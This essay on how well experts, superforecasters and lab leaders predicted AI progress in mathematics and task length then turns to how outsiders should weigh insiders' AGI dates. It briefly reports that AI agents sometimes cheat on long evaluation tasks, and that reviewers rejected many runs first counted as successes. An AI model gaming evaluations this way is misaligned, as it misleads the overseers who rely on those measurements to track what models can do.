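Some of the doubters called the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible because the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. Anyone who gave 5% for this reason may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded more than what AI could do. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, also requires more than a solution, since the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. It is too early to count that forecast as wrong, even if it turns out to be years too late.

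### Insiders were surprised too

The mathematics results don't show that people in the AI industry forecast better than other experts, because every category of expert on the panel that answered the Millennium question gave similar probabilities. The panel's 277 experts included 57 industry professionals, but few of them worked at leading labs, so their answers are weak evidence about what the labs' own mathematics teams expected.

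OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee their own result even a week ahead. On 1 September they heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and they set their newest internal model to work on all six that were still officially open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The team started with about 100 AI agents and later used as many as 10,000. After 88 hours they had a proof, and checking it by computer took another 17.

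These researchers had ample private information. They could use the model and already knew that it was much better at mathematics than Astra. They could tell from this that the attempt was worth making, but they still misjudged its chances. An insider can see from private evidence what a model does today and still not see clearly what 10,000 copies of it will do when they work together.

The rumour came from outside OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products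 had helped improve its models. Whether their data helped affects who deserves credit, and perhaps how original the model's work was. It matters much less for scoring LEAP, because the panel's question also counted substantial help from AI.

### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's measure of task length. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and nearly matched the experts' figure before the survey closed.

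METR published new measurements in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It is probably unfair to compare this length with the experts' forecast, which seems less than a tenth as long, because METR's best-known figure is for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Those tasks are longer than the ones it completes 80% of the time.

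We can roughly convert between 50% and 80% figures. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% figure of about 12 hours and the best 80% figure was 1.5 hours, a ratio of about eight. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers from METR's data that this ratio stays roughly constant as models improve. If the working week is a 50% figure and means 40 hours, the 80% figure should be about 5 hours. The experts' forecast would then be about a third too low, a much smaller miss than in mathematics.

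Their longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If the task length starts at 5 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach eight hours about two and a half months later, in early 2027.

One of the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also turned out to be too cautious. The researcher's assumptions implied that AI would reach 40-hour tasks in about spring 2027, several months later than METR's new result suggests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Within two months, that forecast already felt much too conservative to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

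None of these measurements is very precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. AI agents also sometimes cheat. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs on tasks longer than eight hours that had first counted as successes.

Equal multiples of task length don't mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early pace didn't slow, although forecasters who expected it to had a reasonable argument.

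### What lab leaders predicted

| Speaker and date | Claim | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | In "two or three years", AI could seem like a "generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Roughly right |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | December 2025 | Wrong |
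| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and its partners would solve a Millennium problem within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed, but OpenAI solved it two months later |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | True of Anthropic by his account, but not of the industry |

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that within two or three years a model could seem human-level in an hour's conversation, but that it might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. People often shorten this to "human-level AI in two or three years", which would make it a miss by most definitions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Those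 conversations were much shorter than the one Amodei described, but models have improved a great deal since then, so his claim should count as roughly right.

His claim about code is harder to score because he didn't say whose code he meant. A LEAP panelist took it to mean all coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud". On that reading it was clearly wrong. Even at Google, AI's share of new code was "well over 30%" that April, according to Sundar Pichai, still far from 90%. In October 2025 Amodei replied that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He may have been right about Anthropic, but his listeners in March had no reason to think he meant only that. Amodei seems to have seen a real change early and assumed that the rest of the world would follow within months. An outsider can correct for this error by asking whether a leader's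 forecast is about the lab or about everyone.

Musk's forecasts can't be defended in the same way. When he made his December 2024 prediction, the best models still failed at many tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour, and the best models a year later completed five-hour tasks only about half of the time. He did hedge by saying "increasingly likely" rather than "certain". As another panelist pointed out, Musk had also been wrong about driverless cars for years, so listeners had good reason to discount his AGI dates before any of them arrived.

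Hassabis correctly predicted which problem would be solved, but the proof came two months after his date, and his own team didn't produce it. About seven months after he made his forecast, the median expert still gave AI only a 10% chance of solving any Millennium problem by 2027.

Five claims from three people are far too few to average, and the differences between the speakers matter more. Todd found that company leaders as a group were slightly too optimistic, which fits Amodei and Hassabis but not Musk. All five claims covered at most the next three years, so they are little evidence of how well the same people can forecast something ten years away.

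Other forecasts can soon be checked, starting with Altman's suggestion that OpenAI might have an AGI-level system by the end of 2026. Amodei's Davos forecast can be checked a year later. Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

### Who changed their minds in November

Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of the labs' leaders on his podcast, moved towards their dates on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

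Patel had listened to insiders' arguments for years without accepting their dates, then changed his mind after seeing public results. This suggests that the evidence persuaded him more than being around insiders did. It is also consistent with insiders having seen something real before the public did, although OpenAI's surprise at its own proof shows that they hadn't seen all of it.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW (November 2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Kokotajlo's group had also moved its dates that month. Forecasters who follow the same news tend to change their dates together, so three changes in one month are weaker evidence than three independent changes would be. Patel and Sentinel also already expected very powerful AI well before the LEAP panel's median date of 2050, so neither was much of a sceptic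 to begin with.

People who change their minds also get more attention than those who don't. LEAP gives a more balanced picture because the same people answered the same question twice. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most answers changed little, though 15% of people raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. Both rounds came before the autumn's mathematics results, so the next round should show whether Patel's reaction was typical.

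Ege Erdil, who debated AI's future with Kokotajlo and others on Patel's podcast in late November, wasn't persuaded. His median date for full automation was 2040. He and Matthew Barnett had given some of his reasons in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research takes much more than abstract reasoning, including practical experiments and work with other people. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would therefore need abilities that also let it do many other jobs, and those abilities would take time to develop. On this view, a brilliant proof shows ability in one part of research but is weak evidence about the rest.

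Incentives don't easily explain Erdil's later date. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate all work, so he would seem to gain from enthusiasm about AI. He also isn't a sceptic by the profession's standards, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation in 2116. Full automation depends on businesses as well as machines, so someone could agree with Erdil about 2040 and still expect AGI several years earlier.

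### What mathematics can show about AGI

The 2026 proofs undermine one common argument for late AGI dates, that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Experts used it in 2025 to explain why the Millennium problems were out of reach, and two have now been solved. The claim that AI would first need an entirely new design also looks wrong, at least for mathematics, unless the labs' internal models work very differently from those of 2025.

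But mathematics has an advantage that most work lacks, which is that a computer can check a finished proof. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success. With 10,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

Without a checker, someone picking one of the 10,000 attempts at random would be right only 0.1% of the time. OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages, so their attempts were not independent, and mathematicians don't pick proofs at random. Still, the example shows how a company can turn an unreliable model into a reliable source of proofs by spending more money. Willison estimated that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The agents solved only one of the six problems they attempted.

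A manager deciding whether to close a factory can't make 10,000 attempts and keep the best. A computer can't quickly check the decision either, because the results may take years to appear and nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. AI research falls somewhere between this and mathematics. Researchers can test a new training method by running an experiment, but a large one may take weeks and use computers that other projects need. Whether AI development will follow mathematics, as Patel expects, depends partly on how much these delays matter.

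Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed to prove in 167 years, also involved an expert. Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics and then steered Claude towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He said that Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The result was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code with no ordinary paper to explain it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step was valid.

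Models have done less well on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal likewise reports that no model met METR's standard on tasks that call for judgement rather than a checkable answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* partly explains the difference. Its tasks come with clear instructions and suit someone new to a project, whereas most jobs depend on past conversations, familiarity with the work and dealing with other people.

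Abilities also vary between technical subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 points on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gap between these two very strong models is small, but it shows that the leader in mathematics isn't necessarily the leader in other subjects.

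How far the proofs should move someone's AGI date therefore depends on why they chose a late one. A researcher who expected AGI in 2060 because machines couldn't have original ideas has lost the main reason for that date, but one who expected it then because most jobs are messy, hard to check and full of unwritten knowledge has learned much less from the Riemann hypothesis. The second researcher should pay more attention to whether the next models can pass tests like Epoch's.

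## How much should an outsider discount an insider's date?

An insider's forecast is evidence about AGI only to the extent that the insider would have said something else if the facts were different. The likelihood ratio, the multiplier in the earlier example of lab staff, measures this. It is the probability that someone would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

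Suppose an insider would say "by 2028" with probability 0.9 if AGI will arrive by then, and 0.6 if it won't. The statement is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2028 as if it won't. A listener who had put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 30% started with odds of 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 45 to 70, which is a probability of about 39%.

These numbers are invented, and most of the argument about insiders is over the 0.6. A listener who puts it at 0.3 should move from 30% to 56%, while one who puts it at 0.8 should move only to about 33%.

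An outsider who discounts an insider's date moves their own estimate less far towards it, rather than adding a fixed number of years, such as five, to it. A fixed correction works when the error is steady, as with a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. Nobody has measured a steady error in lab insiders' dates, and the leaders' past misses varied a lot in size.

### Ten insiders who agree

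Suppose ten insiders all say "by 2028". If their statements were independent, the listener could multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which would raise a probability of 30% to 96%. But the insiders may have influenced one another's views, in which case their statements would justify a smaller increase.

The philosopher Goldman (2001) shows in *Experts* that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who would agree equally often in both cases, such as a guru's obedient follower, a "non-discriminating reflector". Their agreement adds no evidence. If the ten insiders merely repeat two senior researchers who reached their views separately, the combined ratio is only 1.5², or 2.25, and the listener should raise their probability only to 49%.

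Insiders' statements can also depend on one another when nobody has copied anyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab hires only people who will say "by 2028". If it doesn't hire that way, each employee independently says so with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it isn't. For a single employee, these assumptions give the same 0.9 and 0.6 as before. For ten employees who all say "by 2028", the ratio is

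(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 1.11.

If all ten employees agree, the listener should move only from 30% to 32%, less than after hearing one employee, because unanimity mostly reflects how the lab hires. If three disagreed, the other seven would be much more persuasive, since the dissent would prove that the lab doesn't hire only believers. Real hiring lets some doubters through, so the effect would be weaker in practice, but an outsider still has reason to trust a lab's majority more when some employees disagree.

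Shared pay and culture can also push all insiders' dates in the same direction. According to *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries* (Guerrero, 2021), relying on experts with a stake in the answer is most problematic when everyone with the relevant knowledge has a stake and their interests all favor the same answer.

Coady argued in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's rule is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. For example, followers may be informative if they choose carefully whom to follow. If 50 good engineers could have adopted the views of any of five senior researchers and all picked the same one, their choice is some evidence that the researcher has good judgement.

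Experts who influence one another can still be reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, pointed out that experts who explain their reasoning to one another become less independent, but may catch errors that each would have missed alone. This works best when they have different skills, because identical experts would only recheck the same evidence. An outsider could therefore learn more from a chip designer, an economist and a training researcher who had argued over a date than from ten training researchers who already agreed.

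An outsider should also discount a date more if a reporter selected it from several insiders' answers. Robertson discusses "expert mining" in American courts, in which one side consults many experts and shows the jury only the most favourable opinion. A reporter can do the same by accident. Suppose each insider says "by 2028" with probability 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it isn't, so a randomly chosen insider's statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reporter asks ten insiders and prints the earliest date, the chance of printing "by 2028" is 97% if AGI is near and 65% if it isn't, and the ratio falls to 1.5. One proposed remedy in court is to make each side disclose how many experts it consulted. Reporters could likewise disclose how many insiders they asked.

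### Explaining a belief does not refute it

It is easy to come up with an unflattering explanation for an insider's date. Perhaps he read an exciting book at 25, joined a lab full of people who had read it too, and now owns $2 million of its shares. Philosophers call an argument that attacks a belief by pointing to its origins a debunking argument. According to *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland 2022), a sound debunking argument removes a belief's rational support without showing that the belief is false.

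To discount a belief because of its origins, a critic has to show that whatever produced it was a poor guide to the truth. Showing that the origins were accidental is not enough. In Egeland's example, someone raised by a tribe of flat-earthers would have believed that the earth is flat, but that gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round.

*The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) gives the example of a car's fuel gauge that reads "full". If a friend finds the gauge is reliable, the driver has more reason to believe it. If the wire to the tank has been cut, the driver has lost a reason to think the tank is full but gained no reason to think it is empty. If the gauge is wired backwards, "full" is evidence that the tank is empty.

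Showing that selection and pay produced an insider's date establishes at most that the insider was equally likely to say "soon" whether AGI was near or distant. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener goes back to the 30% they started with. Critics who go on to conclude that AGI must be far away would be right only if insiders were more likely to say "soon" when AGI was distant. This is possible, since a lab whose research had stalled might talk more about AGI to keep its investors, but a critic would need evidence that it happens.

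Sometimes the cause of a belief is also good evidence for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that he is called Owen. An engineer who expects AGI soon because an unreleased model solved a problem she had thought impossible is in a similar position. People can also acquire good evidence after they form a belief. McBrayer gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who is said to have come to think that benzene is ring-shaped after dreaming of a snake eating its tail. He later confirmed the idea by experiment, and it would have been silly to criticise his results because of the dream.

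Outsiders are in a weaker position because they usually can't see the experiments. They reason that people at the labs are confident and so must have seen something. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, defends inferring that a belief is likely true from the best explanation of why people hold it, but notes that a rival explanation can defeat the inference. Selection, pay and culture provide a rival explanation, so they can weaken an outsider's reason for trusting an engineer's date without affecting the engineer's own reasons for holding it.

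Evidence an outsider can examine directly matters more than any of this. McBrayer compares it to drawing a marble from an urn in which 90% are white. You should expect a white marble until you open your hand and see a black one. Someone who has studied METR's published measurements, for instance, doesn't much need to know why any particular insider first expected AGI early. AI Impacts similarly limits its warning about selection to forecasts based on personal judgement rather than on explicit procedures that others can check for bias.

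How reliable an insider seems also depends on which forecasts we count. McBrayer discusses a theory that people have a mental system for detecting other agents. The system looks reliable if we count how often it correctly notices another person, but unreliable if we count only ghosts and goblins. Lab leaders likewise look fairly good if we count their forecasts of the next year or two and leave out Musk's, but almost nobody has a record on AGI dates ten years ahead. Defenders and critics can each choose the category that suits them, so it helps to ask which past forecasts most resemble the one in question.

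### Outsiders have motives too

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Suppose a professor would say "not before 2040" with probability 0.9 if AGI isn't near, and 0.6 even if it is, because early dates sound foolish in the professor's department. This statement is as weak a piece of evidence as the insider's "by 2028", so a listener who hears both should return to 30%.

Selection also affects the people who stay outside the labs, though usually less. AI Impacts notes that when optimists leave a larger group, those who remain are somewhat too pessimistic on average. In the earlier example, where labs hire only the tenth of researchers who expect AGI soonest, the median expected wait would be about 22 years among the remaining researchers, compared with 20 among all researchers.

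Other outsiders' dates need their own discounts. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI are probably more interested in its future than those who ignore the invitation. A critic who has argued for ten years that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed to announce that AGI is two years away, and may lose readers and speaking invitations.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, sets out a fair test for when to discount someone's word. The listener needs reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements of this kind and that it applies to this person. The listener must also know of nothing that offsets it. For example, a father is normally a poor judge of a music contest his son is playing in, but the listener can't assume he is biased if he judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students.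 A lab executive's long public record of accurate forecasts could be a similar offsetting factor.

Most of us apply such tests unevenly. Ballantyne reviews research showing that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than did students who agreed with it. Introspection doesn't help much, because biased judgements feel the same as unbiased ones. Ballantyne compares this to a pilot short of oxygen at high altitude, who feels fine and needs an instrument to detect the problem. A crude check for AGI dates is to write down, before finding out what either predicts, how far you would trust a lab engineer and a sceptical professor.

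### Which statements deserve more weight

Some insider statements are much better evidence than a bare date. The table ranks four kinds of statement from weakest to strongest. Each probability is an assumed chance that an insider picked in advance would make such a statement or, in the last row, would make it and turn out to be right.

| What the insider says | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | Ratio | 30% becomes |
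|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general date, such as "by 2028" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| "I expected it much later before I joined" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 46% |
| An early date that costs the speaker something | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 63% |
| A specific claim that soon comes true | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% |

**A general date** deserves the least weight because selection, pay and culture all make insiders more likely to give an early one, whether or not AGI is near. They also risk little by giving it, and nobody can check it for years.

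**A change of mind since joining** is better because the views someone brought to the lab can't explain it. Guerrero distinguishes "Lovers", whose interest in a subject led them to become experts, from "Learners", who became experts and then came to care. An engineer who joined expecting AGI in 2055 and now says 2029 is more like a Learner, and is less likely to have looked only for evidence on one side. Pay and colleagues could still have caused the change, but they are much less likely to explain a move to a later date, so such a move deserves more weight. A written record of the old date also helps, since people misremember what they used to think.

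**A statement against interest** is more informative because the usual motives would have discouraged it. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Suppose that 38% of the drugs really were poor, that the companies studied the same mix of drugs, and that they never condemned a good one. A favourable company report would then raise the chance that a drug was good only from 62% to 65%, while an unfavourable one would settle the matter. (In reality, companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, which would explain some of the difference.)

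Early AGI dates seldom go against an insider's interests, so this kind of evidence is rare. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which probably cost him millions of dollars, comes close, although he gave no date. But the ratio of 4 in the table is for a person chosen in advance. In a lab of 5,000 people, the same assumptions predict about 200 costly protests if AGI is near and 50 if it isn't. The public would hear of at least one either way, so the number of protests is much more informative than the fact that one happened.

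Outsiders can also easily overlook some of a speaker's interests. Guerrero separates narrow interests, such as the wealth and health of one's own family, from broad ones, such as a cause one thinks good for the world. Someone who gives up shares to warn about AI acts against a narrow interest but may be serving a broad one. Guerrero accepts that courts should exclude jurors with a narrow interest in a case, but argues that courts should not let lawyers remove knowledgeable people merely because they care about the subject. By that standard, an outsider should listen to people who campaign about AI but remember that they want to persuade.

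**A specific claim that can be checked soon** ranks highest because the listener will eventually be able to check it without judging the speaker's motives. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can make it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Goldman thinks a record of such successes may be the best evidence a non-expert can get about whom to trust.

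Until the date arrives, the claim deserves less weight than the table gives it, but more than a vague claim, because the speaker has risked being publicly wrong. The claim should also address what the listener doubts. For example, someone who doubts that AI can manage ordinary office work could ask the insider which office tasks the next model will be able to do by the summer that existing models can't.
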